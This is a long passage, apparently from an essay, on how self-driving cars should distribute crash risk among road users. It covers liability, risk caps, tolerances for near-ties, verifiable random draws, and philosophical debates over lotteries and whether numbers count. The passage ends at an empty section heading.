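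In their worked example, a car must hit a pedestrian under 18, another car or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence.

| Moral profile | At 15 m/s | At 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 7.5 m/s, hitting the wall would not injure the passengers severely, so the altruistic car hits the wall to protect the pedestrian. At 15 m/s, the wall would injure them severely, so the car hits the pedestrian instead, at a speed much more likely to kill. The altruistic profile therefore limits the passengers' risk but not the pedestrian's. Many people would find that hard to accept in a profile called altruistic, especially as the passengers chose to travel by car.

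Evans and colleagues do not let the car add up different people's claims, but the number of people can still affect the ranking. Of two vehicles, the one with more high-valence occupants ranks first. In their example, they also rank people partly by age, though they acknowledge that the German guidelines may allow only broad categories such as pedestrian and cyclist.

### Who created the danger

Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that a fair distribution of risk also depends on how the danger arose. In one case, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where one man is walking. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not swerve, even though three people would be hit instead of one, because the students' recklessness forced the choice.

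In a second case, the three are marathon runners who followed misleading signs onto an open road and reasonably believe it is closed to traffic. They caused the danger but could not have foreseen it, so the driver should swerve and endanger one person instead of three.

On this view, people are liable to bear a risk if they voluntarily did something that they should have known might create it, and could have avoided doing so without unreasonable sacrifice. Liability differs from blame. The students don't deserve to die, but they have a weaker complaint about being put at risk than the man on the footpath does. The view would also help to define who is "involved" in creating a risk, which the German Ethics Commission left open. In the failing-brakes example, the cyclists and pedestrians would count as uninvolved.

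The car's user, however, would be involved, because Kauppinen argues that even someone who maintains a self-driving car carefully has chosen an activity that might endanger others. If the car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather in a park or drive into a ravine, the user should by default bear more of the risk. Because the user's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose the ravine with a probability of 4/5 and the sunbather with a probability of 1/5. If either crash had a 0.5 chance of killing someone, the user's risk of death would be 0.40 and the sunbather's 0.10. The odds are unequal because the liability is unequal, so the random choice divides the burden rather than breaking a tie.

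Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that the unlucky user did only what other users do. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability. The reply is reasonable for someone driving for fun but weaker for someone with no other way to reach a hospital, because Kauppinen's own theory excuses people whose alternatives would be too burdensome. A car would need information about the purpose of the trip to apply the theory correctly.

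The same problem arises outside the car. Telling the students from the marathon runners requires knowing what they believed and why they were running. Kauppinen doubts that cars will be able to make such judgements in the near future, and suggests that human drivers might take over where they matter. But a driver who was reading until a moment before a crash is unlikely to judge anyone's responsibility well.

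The Munich planner uses simpler evidence. It calculates the area each person could reach while obeying traffic rules. If a collision would happen outside that area, it can assign responsibility to that person. It also assigns motor vehicles a small amount of responsibility because of the danger they bring to traffic. But if both groups of runners broke the same rule, it would discount their risks equally, and it would also discount the risk to a child who ran into the road. Excusing the child would mean considering their age, which the law forbids when the car must choose between lives.

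The published formula also has a problem. Geisslinger and colleagues give average risk and responsibility the same weight so that the planner never increases a responsible person's risk for its own sake. But J_B divides the risks by the number of road users, and J_R does not. With four road users, each person's risk counts for 0.25 in J_B. A responsibility of 0.5 would subtract 0.5 and leave a weight of −0.25, so increasing that person's risk would improve a plan's score. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would correct this.

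### Caps and weights

Most of these protections are terms in a cost function, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them. Suppose designers add the worst-off person's risk, multiplied by a weight w, to the total expected deaths. The total for staying in lane is then 0.50 + 0.25w, and the total for steering right is 0.30 + 0.30w. The car stays in its lane only if w is above 4. With a third pedestrian in the lane, w would have to be above 9, and for any fixed weight, enough pedestrians in the lane would make the car steer right. Unlike maximin, this method takes account of how many people are at risk, but it lets the optimiser trade the worst-off person's safety for fewer expected deaths.

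The four terms in J_risk work this way, and so does the collective cost. But maximin is binding if the car uses it to rank options, because no benefit to others can outweigh a loss to the worst-off person. Leben also describes a steering method that adds a pull towards the destination to a push away from harm. Maximin is no longer binding in that method because, as Leben accepts, strong enough goals could override the moral term.

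R_max is different because the Munich planner applies this cap on risk before comparing costs. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the cap, the car stays behind them, however much time overtaking would save. Geisslinger and colleagues set no value for the cap. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication but want society to decide. The cap applies to one planned trajectory at a time, so it does not limit the risk that builds up over a journey.

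The cap applies only when at least one trajectory satisfies it. The table shows the cap's effect in the failing-brakes example, with the pavement excluded. Here the car minimises total harm among the options within the cap, or among all three if none satisfies it.

| Cap on each person's risk | Options within the cap | Choice | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | All three | Steer right | 0.30 |
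| 0.28 | Stay in lane | Stay in lane | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | None | Steer right | 0.30 |

Lowering the cap from 0.28 to 0.20 increases the highest risk that anyone faces, because no option can meet the lower cap, so it has no effect. Risk caps can therefore limit the optimiser in ordinary driving, but in an emergency the fallback rule may matter more than the cap.

The fallback could instead depend on how far each option exceeds the cap. With a cap of 0.20, staying in lane puts two pedestrians over it by 0.05 each, steering right puts one cyclist over it by 0.10, and steering left puts the other cyclist over it by 0.11. Minimising the largest excess would keep the car in its lane, again ignoring how many people are affected. Minimising the total excess would leave staying in lane and steering right tied at 0.10, so the car would still have to choose between them.

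## When two options count as tied, and how a draw would be made

In the failing-brakes example, staying in lane and steering right each exceeded a risk cap by a total of 0.10. They tied exactly because the numbers were invented and round. A real planner's estimates run to about 16 digits, and two of them almost never match exactly. Designers who want a draw therefore have to decide which unequal options count as tied, and why.

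### Four reasons to call a tie

Two options may count as tied because their estimates are equal. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which ranks driving plans by the rules they break, says that two plans could be equivalent "in theory" if they broke only equivalent rules and had the same scores. Rounding errors can give different scores to options that carry the same total risk. A standard computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004, so a path that exposes two people to risks of 0.1 and 0.2 would score worse than one that exposes a single person to a risk of 0.3. Exact ties are common only if designers make the scores coarse, for example by using a few categories of severity.

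Measurement error is a more common reason to count two options as tied. Suppose the estimates for the two cyclists have independent errors, each with a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.05. The difference between the estimates then has a typical error of about 0.07, so a measured gap of 0.01 means only about a 56% chance that steering right is safer. An error that both estimates share, such as the wrong injury curve, matters less, so designers need to know the error in the difference, not just in each estimate.

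A strict optimiser would still steer right, because 56% is better than 50%, and calling the options tied does give up a small expected benefit. The argument for a tie is that such weak evidence is a poor reason for choosing which of two people to endanger. The strength of that argument depends on how much it matters to give both people an equal chance.

Options can also tie because the software has to ignore a difference it could detect, such as age or, in Goodall's case, a helmet. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that such a ban is incomplete because impartiality, as they define it, means only that personal characteristics don't influence the decision. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, impartiality rules out choosing by gender but doesn't determine whom the car hits. Designers have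 to add a decision rule, such as a random draw, alternation or staying on course.

Finally, the options may involve harms so different that neither is worse and yet they aren't equal.

### Harms that may not be comparable

Suppose one path would leave a cyclist paralysed and with a broken arm, and another would expose a different cyclist to a 0.2 chance of death. Someone might judge that neither is worse and still hesitate to call them equally bad. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, defends an argument that this hesitation can be correct. Ronald de Sousa introduced the argument, and Chang calls it the small-improvement argument. It has three premises:

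1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good. In Chang's example, A is a career in law and B is a career in philosophy. An extra $1,000 improves the legal career but doesn't necessarily make it better than the philosophical one. Similarly, sparing the first cyclist the broken arm would clearly improve that path, but might not make it better than the path with a 0.2 chance of death.

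Chang argues that we can't explain every case like the choice between careers by saying that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we just don't know which. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea knows everything relevant to which tastes better to them, and may still judge that neither does, even after the tea is improved slightly. A hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly may have positive evidence that neither shows more talent, rather than no evidence either way.

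Another version of the argument doesn't depend on any particular judgement. A large enough raise makes one career better than the other, and a large enough pay cut makes it worse. If a single dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one, there must be a salary in between at which it is neither better nor worse. The careers can't be equal at that salary, because fifty cents less would then make the first one worse and fifty cents more would make it better, a difference of only a dollar. Chang concludes that two options can be comparable without being better, worse or equal, and calls such options "on a par".

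The replies about coffee and hiring are less convincing for a car. Nobody can judge whether one stranger's paralysis is worse than another's risk of death with the authority a taster has about coffee, and a car's planner has no time to consult a committee. But the argument gives designers a useful test, which is to improve one option and check whether it becomes the better one. Chang's later paper *Hard Choices* advises making the improvement larger than the margin of error. Cutting the left-hand cyclist's risk from 0.31 to 0.10 would clearly make steering left better, so those two options were only hard to tell apart. If a clear improvement still doesn't make either option better, more accurate sensors won't resolve the choice.

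An optimiser with a single cost function can't represent this kind of tie. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that putting all options on one scale assumes that they are all comparable. One of Wang's examples is a self-driving car's planner. Engineers choose its weights because they work in tests, not because anyone defends them as ethical. Rulebooks are more flexible because they can leave two rules unranked. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, suggests the safety of property and the safety of animals as a possible pair. But the designers make that choice when they write the rulebook, and the software only stores it.

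Whether a draw suits such cases is also disputed. *Hard Choices* accepts a coin flip between equally good options, but says that people facing options on a par can commit themselves to what one of them offers. Wang thinks an arbitrary choice is fine between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona but often seems inappropriate when the stakes are grave. Wang also argues that handing the decision to a human is not enough in many settings. A passenger would have perhaps a second to decide, so people would have to work out in advance how paralysis compares with a risk of death. A draw makes more sense as a fallback for comparisons they could not settle.

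### The tolerance and what it costs

For the other kinds of tie, the tolerance, ε, determines which options enter the draw. Suppose m options qualify, with expected harms h₁ to hₘ, where h₁ is the lowest. An equal draw increases the average harm by:

[(h₂ − h₁) + … + (hₘ − h₁)] / m ≤ ε(m − 1)/m

The best option adds nothing, and each of the other m − 1 options adds at most ε. With two options, the draw therefore adds at most ε/2. As the number of options grows, this maximum approaches ε but never reaches it. The table applies the formula to the failing-brakes example, with the pavement excluded.

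| Tolerance | Options in the draw | Average expected deaths | Added by the draw | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Right | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | Right, left | 0.305 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | Right, left, stay in lane | 0.370 | 0.070 | 0.167 |

In 1,000 emergencies like this one, a tolerance of 0.02 would lead to about 305 deaths instead of 300. A tolerance of 0.25 would lead to about 370, because a third of the cars would stay in lane, each endangering two pedestrians. The larger tolerance would let chance override good evidence that one option is much worse.

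The limit applies to estimated harm, so it is only as reliable as the estimates. It also covers only the differences the software counts, so it doesn't limit the extra harm from ignoring the helmet in Goodall's case.

A fixed tolerance can also be too wide when the risks are small. With a tolerance of 0.02, a path with a 0.001 chance of killing someone would tie with one with a 0.02 chance, which is twenty times as high. Designers could avoid this by setting the tolerance as a percentage of the lowest risk. A 5% tolerance would count risks up to 0.315 as tied when the lowest is 0.30, but only up to 0.00105 when the lowest is 0.001.

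A draw also requires a rule for what counts as one option. A planner may generate 30 slightly different paths to the right and 10 to the left. If all 40 counted as tied, an equal draw among paths would endanger the right-hand cyclist three times as often as the left-hand one. The software should first group the paths by whom they endanger, keep the best path in each group and then draw among the groups.

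Engineers already use tolerances to compare results. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) tested two planning methods in 150 recorded traffic scenarios. With a tolerance of 0.001 for each rule, the methods tied in 117 of them. Without a tolerance, differences too small to matter on the road would have decided many of those comparisons.

### Chains of near-ties

Near-ties, unlike exact equality, are not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.02, 0.30 ties with 0.315, and 0.315 ties with 0.33, but 0.30 doesn't tie with 0.33 because they differ by 0.03.

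This causes trouble if a planner compares options in pairs and draws whenever a pair ties. Suppose it compares 0.30 with 0.315 and then compares the winner with 0.33. It chooses 0.33 a quarter of the time, although 0.30 is clearly better. If it starts with 0.33 and 0.315 instead, it never chooses 0.33, so the order in which the program lists the options would affect who gets hurt.

The three-part design avoids this by comparing every option with the best one. The options at 0.30 and 0.315 enter the draw, whatever the order, but the one at 0.33 does not. If a rule later excludes the option at 0.30, the one at 0.33 joins the draw, which is reasonable because no clearly better option remains.

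Designers could instead divide the scale into fixed bands, such as 0.30 to 0.32 and 0.32 to 0.34, and treat all scores in the same band as tied. Ties would then be transitive, but 0.319 would tie with 0.301 and not with 0.321, which is much closer.

Wongpiromsarn uses a threshold for each rule. A plan whose risk is below the threshold scores zero, and a plan above it scores the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold. This keeps the ranking consistent and allows the car to use lower-priority rules to choose between plans that are safe enough. In one example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. Keeping its speed carries a 0.001 chance of a collision. Slowing gently raises the chance to 0.01, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. Braking hard or moving 1 m sideways removes the risk. If the threshold allows a 0.001 chance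 of a collision, the car keeps its speed. If it allows less, the car brakes hard, or moves sideways if the lane-keeping rule allows a 1 m deviation.

This kind of threshold works well for everyday driving but badly for choosing between victims. In the failing-brakes example, a threshold of 0.32 would count the two cyclists as tied, but it would also count a 0.01 risk of death as tied with a 0.31 risk.

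All these methods have a sharp cutoff somewhere. With a tolerance of 0.02, the left-hand cyclist faces a one-half chance of selection if steering left scores 0.3199, and none if it scores 0.3201. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) analyses a related problem in *Buridan's Principle*, named after the donkey that starves between two equal bales of hay. He argues that no mechanism can always make an either-or decision from a continuous input within a fixed time. Adding a rule for what to do when undecided does not solve the problem, because the mechanism must then decide whether it is undecided. In computers, a little extra time makes such failures extremely rare, so a car's software would almost certainly reach an answer. But instead of deciding which option is better, software with a tolerance must decide whether the options are close enough to count as tied. In a note on the paper,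 Lamport makes the same objection to a proposal to settle very close elections by coin toss, since the losing side could dispute whether the count was close enough for a toss.

Designers could avoid an abrupt change at the edge of the tolerance by adjusting the odds gradually. If d is the difference in expected deaths between two options and ε is the tolerance, the car could choose the worse option with probability ½(1 − d/ε). This probability would be one half for an exact tie and would fall to zero at the edge of the tolerance. For the two cyclists, with d = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, it would be one quarter, and the draw would add 0.0025 expected deaths instead of the 0.005 added by an even draw. But the two cyclists would no longer have equal chances.

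### Who should set the tolerance

Engineers can measure how accurately a car estimates differences in harm, but that measurement doesn't determine how much extra harm is acceptable for the sake of equal chances. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies Chang's idea of parity to groups with different interests and unequal power, and concludes that weighing their values is inherently political. Setting the tolerance is political in the same way, because people who expect to travel by car and people who expect to cycle may want it set differently.

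A manufacturer should not set the tolerance from its own measurement error alone, because less accurate sensors would then produce more ties and let the manufacturer attribute deaths to chance more often. A regulator could set a maximum for all cars and require a smaller tolerance from any manufacturer whose estimates are more accurate, so that better sensors would lead to fewer draws.

### Rules before the draw

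Paulo and colleagues describe a car that is about to hit a mother and her child. If it continues straight, both die. If it swerves left, only the child dies, and if it swerves right, only the mother does. A draw among all three options would kill both a third of the time, for an average of 1.33 deaths. Participants in their survey preferred staying on course to a random choice in other dilemmas, but here staying on course would always kill both. Under a rule to save as many lives as possible, the car must swerve, but either direction satisfies the rule. Paulo and colleagues suggest applying that rule first and then drawing between left and right, so that exactly one person dies.

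The order matters for prohibitions too. If the car with failing brakes drew from all four options before applying any rules, it would mount the occupied pavement a quarter of the time.

In the mother-and-child case, the car can rule out continuing straight without counting lives. Swerving left saves the mother and leaves the child no worse off than continuing straight would, and swerving right does the reverse. Continuing straight is therefore worse for one person and better for nobody, so even someone who objects to offsetting one life against another can reject it. Excluding the pedestrians' lane in the failing-brakes example is harder to justify, because turning endangers a cyclist who was safe.

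### Making the draw and proving it was fair

In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) argue that machines are better suited to random choice than people. People find it hard to choose randomly without a device such as a coin, and can't easily prove that they didn't manipulate the toss. A machine can draw instantly and leave a traceable record, for example in a distributed ledger (a record held jointly by several parties). Affected people or independent experts can then check the program code.

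Correct code is not enough, because someone could still tamper with the number it uses. Most software generates "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can predict the results. A chip that measures physical noise is harder to predict. The car could also draw its number before the trip, when nobody knows who will be in its path. One possible procedure is as follows:

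1. Before the trip, the car generates a long random number between 0 and 1 and stores it securely.
2. It sends an independent body a digital fingerprint of the number. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the number, but would expose any later substitution.
3. The independent body replies with a random number of its own. The car adds the two and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so the result is random if either number was.
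4. In a tie, the car lists the options from left to right. With two options, a result below 0.5 selects the left one and any other result selects the right one.

The listing order has to be fixed in advance and unrelated to the people involved. Otherwise, software that already had the result of the draw could order the list to spare a particular person.

After a crash, investigators would need both random numbers, the software version, the tolerance, the estimated harm of each option and any rule that excluded an option. They should also recalculate the harm estimates from the sensor data, because someone could influence the outcome without tampering with the draw, by shifting one estimate by 0.02 so that there was no tie.

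A single result can't show whether the draw is fair, since a fair coin and a biased one can both land on heads. Investigators would need about 400 draws to clearly distinguish a 55:45 split from chance. Real ties are probably too rare to provide that many, so investigators would have to run the same software and random source in tests.

### Drawing once

The car has to keep the result of the draw each time the planner recalculates its path. If it redrew between left and right ten times in a second, the chance of all ten draws agreeing would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Otherwise, the car would usually steer one way and then the other. It could end up near the middle of its lane and hit the two pedestrians, the option it had already rejected.

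An optimiser without a draw can have the same problem, because a little sensor noise can reverse the order of 0.30 and 0.31 from one moment to the next. The planner that Penlington and colleagues tested in ordinary driving recalculated every 0.1 seconds and started each search from its previous plan. They describe this as standard practice, and it makes sudden reversals less likely but doesn't rule them out. People hesitate too, and Lamport suggests that some drivers hit telephone poles because they can't decide in time whether to pass on the left or the right.

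Using the same random number throughout an emergency helps keep the car from switching between tied options, but the car must also store the option it chose. Suppose the number is 0.37. With two tied options, the car selects the left one. If a third option briefly comes within the tolerance, each option gets a third of the range, and the car switches to the middle one.

After committing to an option, the car should choose again if someone steps into the chosen path or a rule now forbids it. For smaller changes, it should switch only if another option becomes better by a margin larger than the tolerance, such as 0.05. The margin should also reflect the danger of reversing a swerve at speed.

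Designers also have to decide when the car should draw. Waiting gives the sensors time to show that one option is clearly better, but a car that waits too long may no longer reach either side. Lamport notes that a driver approaching a tree can avoid this problem by stopping first and deciding afterwards. A car with failing brakes can't stop first, so it has to draw while it can still steer to either side.

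## Is a lottery the fair way to break a tie?

A car that chooses randomly between tied options needs a source of random numbers, a stored result and a record for investigators. A car that always steers right in a tie needs none of these and, if the tie is exact, does no more harm on average. Anyone who favours a lottery has to show that people's chances matter morally as well as what happens to them.

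### Diamond's case for caring about chances

The argument comes from a dispute in economics. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that in 1955 John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from three assumptions. The first is that each person maximises expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The second is that social welfare rises with each person's expected utility, and the third is that society also chooses by maximising expected utility.

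In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected to the third assumption, which implies that any lottery between two equally good options is exactly as good as either one. Suppose a car must steer towards one of two cyclists, and the cyclist it steers towards would face a 0.30 chance of death.

| Policy | Left cyclist's risk | Right cyclist's risk | Expected deaths |
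|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Even draw | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

An optimiser that counts only expected deaths gives all three policies the same score. Diamond thought society should prefer the lottery, because it gives both people a "fair shake".

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the table leaves out how the outcomes come about. A cyclist's death under a rule that always picked that side could count as a worse outcome than the same death after a fair draw. Ordinary expected utility then favours the draw. But this reply requires giving unfairness a weight, and the size of that weight matters when the tie is only approximate. In the failing-brakes example, where the risks are 0.30 and 0.31, the draw adds 0.005 expected deaths. It is worthwhile only if always steering right is unfair enough to outweigh a 0.005 chance of someone's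 death. Diamond's example shows at most that the weight is above zero.

### Broome's theory of claims

The philosopher John Broome offers an explanation of why the draw is fairer. On this theory, which Piller sets out in detail, fairness concerns claims. A person has a claim to a good if someone else has a duty to that person to provide it, as parents have a duty to attend to their children. Claims create two separate requirements:

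- People's claims should be satisfied.
- They should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts.

Only the second is a requirement of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one dose of a drug, giving it to neither is fair, since both get the same. It is also a terrible decision because, on Broome's theory, the first requirement and the good the drug would do outweigh the unfairness of giving it to only one patient. A lottery is second best in terms of fairness. One patient still gets the whole dose and the other nothing, but each has had an equal chance, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".

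Piller thinks people sometimes prefer perfect fairness to a lottery. Two children who can't agree on a Sunday outing may both choose to stay at home rather than risk the other winning. In the earlier case of the mother and child, the equivalent would be to drive straight on, which would be grotesque because it would treat them equally by killing both.

Many philosophers find it odd to call that outcome fair in any sense. Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, prefers to say that fairness involves equal and maximal concern. On this view, a rescuer who could give two people a 50% chance each but gave them only 10% each would treat them unfairly. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a car, since it should spare whoever it can on either view.

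If the claims differ in strength, Broome's theory supports a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance matches the relative strength of their claim. Kauppinen's 4/5 chance of the ravine and 1/5 chance of the sunbather have this structure. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (2016) discusses an objection by James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood, who consider weighted lotteries unacceptable for indivisible goods. Part of their case is that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. This is a serious problem for Kauppinen's odds, because an engineer who knows only that the user is slightly more liable than the sunbather can't work out whether to program 4/5 or 3/5. An even draw between equal claims avoids this problem.

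Designers still have to decide what people have a claim to. Piller gives the example of scarce medical treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient's claim is stronger than an old one's. If they only have a claim to treatment when they are ill, their claims are equal. The German and European bans on weighting personal characteristics fit the second view, since under them everyone on the road has the same claim to be kept from harm, however many years they have left.

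### Taurek's coin

So far the lottery has decided between individuals with equal claims. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, would also toss a coin between one person and five. In his example, six people will die without a certain drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the others needs only a fifth of it. Most people think that, other things being equal, the drug's owner must save the five. Taurek's coin toss would instead give each of the six an even chance of surviving, and he would do the same for one person against fifty.

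Taurek first supposes that the drug's owner knows and likes David. Many people would allow the owner to save him instead of five strangers. But if the five deaths were so much worse than David's that everyone had a duty to prevent them, merely liking David could hardly cancel that duty. It wouldn't cancel a contractual duty to deliver the drug to the five, or an army doctor's duty to treat five soldiers.

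In the next case, David owns the drug, and Taurek argues that he may keep it. If someone objects that five deaths are worse than one, David can ask "Worse for whom?", because his own death is worse for him. If David may choose to save himself, someone else who owns the drug may also choose to save him.

Both cases rest on Taurek's view that losses to different people don't add up. Fifty people with mild headaches do not produce a migraine that anyone feels. When five people die, none of them loses more than David would if he died. Someone who can save either five equally valuable paintings or a sixth from a fire should save the five, because paintings matter for their value to the owner. Taurek thinks people matter differently, because each of them cares about their own life.

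Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, argues against the step from what David may do to what a third party may do. Someone may be allowed to save their own arm rather than a stranger's life because the sacrifice would be theirs, but a bystander who would lose nothing has no such excuse. Parfit also denies that counting people means treating them like paintings. He argues that "more count for more" because a rescuer who gives equal weight to saving each person will give more weight to saving five.

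Parfit's first reply is especially strong when applied to a car's software, which has no life of its own to protect and no friends among the pedestrians. Taurek also sets aside special obligations, and a manufacturer that puts cars on public roads has obligations to everyone they might hit. These two points would not refute Taurek's claim that losses don't add up. A designer who accepted that claim would have little use for the harm formula, H, which adds up risks to different people.

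Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. This supports the order of steps in the three-part design, which uses a lottery only when there is no clear difference in expected harm.

### Lotteries that override numbers

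A lottery between equal groups adds no expected deaths, and Taurek's critics can accept it. Saunders notes that coin tosses become controversial only when the groups differ in size. Between unequal groups, any lottery that gives the smaller group a chance increases expected deaths, as when a rescuer can save either A or both B and C, and whoever isn't saved dies.

| Procedure | A's chance of survival | B's and C's chance | Expected deaths |
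|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the larger group | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Even coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

With the even coin, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths. In a proportional lottery, each group's chance of being saved matches its share of the people, so one person dies two-thirds of the time and two die a third of the time, an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 deaths.

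The gap in average deaths between the two lotteries widens as the larger group grows. For one person against n, the coin gives an average of (n + 1)/2 deaths, and the proportional lottery gives 2n/(n + 1). With 50 people in the larger group, that is 25.5 deaths against 1.96. However large the group, the proportional lottery adds less than one expected death to the one that is unavoidable. This greatly weakens the philosopher Iwao Hirose's objection that a lottery might save one person instead of a million, since the chance of that under the proportional lottery would be about one in a million.

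T. M. Scanlon, another critic of Taurek, objects that tossing a coin gives the extra person no weight. Suppose a rescuer is about to toss a coin between A and B, then notices C next to B. If the rescuer tosses it anyway, C's presence makes no difference. Scanlon concludes that the rescuer should save the larger group. Saunders replies that always saving the larger group can also give a person no weight. If three people are in danger on one side and one on the other, adding a second person to the smaller side changes nothing, since the rescuer still saves the three. In a proportional lottery, adding that person raises the smaller side's chance from 25% to 40%.

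### Timmermann's individualist lottery

Jens Timmermann's individualist lottery, published in 2004, gives chances to people instead of groups. Suppose a rescuer can save either A or both B and C, but not all three. The rescuer spins a wheel with an equal segment for each person. If it stops at A, the rescuer saves A. If it stops at B or C, the rescuer saves that person and then the other as well, because they are in the same place and nobody else loses by it.

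A therefore survives one time in three, and B and C survive two times in three. These are the odds of the proportional lottery, but Timmermann gets them by giving each person one segment of the wheel, not by comparing the sizes of the groups. C's presence helps B only because a rescuer who has reached C can also save B without making A worse off.

The two methods can give different odds when the groups overlap. In a case Taurek mentions, one option saves only A, another saves A and B, and a third saves only C. A lottery that weighted each option by the number of people it saves would choose the first option a quarter of the time, and B would die even though A and B could both have been saved. With Timmermann's wheel, a rescuer who draws A saves B too, so A and B survive two times in three. Giving everyone equal chances does worse in some overlapping cases. Bradley, in *Saving People and Flipping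 Coins*, attributes to Taurek the principle that everyone should have the greatest chance of survival compatible with everyone else having the same chance. If one option saves A and B and another saves B and C, B survives either way, so the only way to give all three the same chance is to save nobody.

Philosophers disagree about the right odds for such cases. Gerard Vong criticised Timmermann's lottery and devised a more complex one, but *Absolute fairness and weighted lotteries* finds that the standard behind his criticism contradicts basic requirements for any weighted lottery.

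Saunders examines two objections that Hirose raises to proportional odds. One is that if each person is entitled to an equal chance of 1/3, B and C may not pool their chances. The rescuer should then save A a third of the time, B and C a third of the time, and nobody the rest of the time. Because that is wasteful, the rescuer should instead raise everyone's chance to the highest equal level, 1/2, which is the same as Taurek's coin toss. *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011) also concludes that people who reject consequentialism should toss a coin rather than spin a wheel, if they must do one or the other.

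In Hirose's second objection, the rescuer instead uses the wheel to choose who will not be saved. If it stops at B, the rescuer goes to A, and C dies along with B. A now survives two times in three, and the larger group only one time in three. Saunders answers by drawing in two stages. If the wheel stops at A, the rescuer saves B and C. If it stops at B, A and C are still in competition, so the rescuer tosses a coin between them and, if C wins, saves B as well. The same applies if it stops at C. A then survives with a probability of 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, as before.

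Programmers could easily make this mistake, because a crash planner lists the people each path would hit, not the people it would save. If the software drew one name at random from everyone at risk and took the path that hit that person, it would hit the pair two times in three. If every collision were fatal, this would cause an average of 5/3 deaths, more than an even coin would. The software would avoid this problem by drawing between groups of paths after the optimiser has excluded the clearly worse ones.

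The three-part design uses none of these weighted lotteries. If steering left would kill one person and steering right would kill two, the car steers left every time. A designer who wanted to give the lone person a chance would have to defend an average of one extra death in every three such cases.

### Does a chance of survival benefit the person who dies?

A cyclist who loses the draw and dies seems to have gained nothing from the earlier chance of surviving. In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning develops this thought into a general argument that there is no duty to hold a lottery, even between two people with equal claims.

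Henning mainly argues against the idea of surrogate satisfaction. Suppose several hungry people need the same can of food. Someone gives each of them a can opener and then gives the can to one of them. Under this procedure, everyone has a reason to want an opener, but those who go hungry are no better off than if the winner had received both the can and the only opener. Henning thinks chances are similar. People want a high chance of rescue because they want to be rescued, and the chance has no value beyond that.

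In a second example, a rescuer will either toss a coin between two people or save the one whose name is already written on a piece of paper. Neither person knows whose name it is, and both names seem equally likely. Henning sees no reason for either of them to pay for the coin toss, since their prospects look the same either way. Someone who thought their own name was slightly more likely to be on the paper should prefer the paper. Counting the chance as an additional good would mean counting the prospect of survival twice.

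The case of a car that always steers right in a tie closely resembles that of the piece of paper. Most people have no idea before setting out which side they would be on, so the fixed rule offers them the same prospects as a draw. If Henning is right, nobody can complain about the fixed rule just because it didn't give them a chance.

Saunders has argued that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have one than not, but Henning can explain that preference by the value of survival alone. A better defence is that a lottery keeps unjust influences out of the decision, which Saunders (2008) also points out in *The equality of lotteries*, a paper about school places in Brighton and Hove. An auction, for example, would favour the rich. In a car, a draw keeps out any bias the designers might have built in, knowingly or not, when they chose a side or ordered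 a list. That is a reason to use a draw even if having had a chance does the loser no good, though it is only as strong as the suspicion that something would otherwise bias the choice.

Henning accepts that lotteries can be a practical way to decide and opposes only the claim that morality demands them. Practicality is enough to justify a lottery between options with equal expected harm, but not between options that are only nearly tied. If having a chance has no value in itself, only protection against bias could justify the extra 0.005 expected deaths in the failing-brakes example, and designers would need evidence that the bias is serious enough to do so.

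Henning also notes that a lottery gives someone a 50% chance only if the result is binding, which is another reason for a car to keep to its first draw.

### Is who stands where already a matter of luck?

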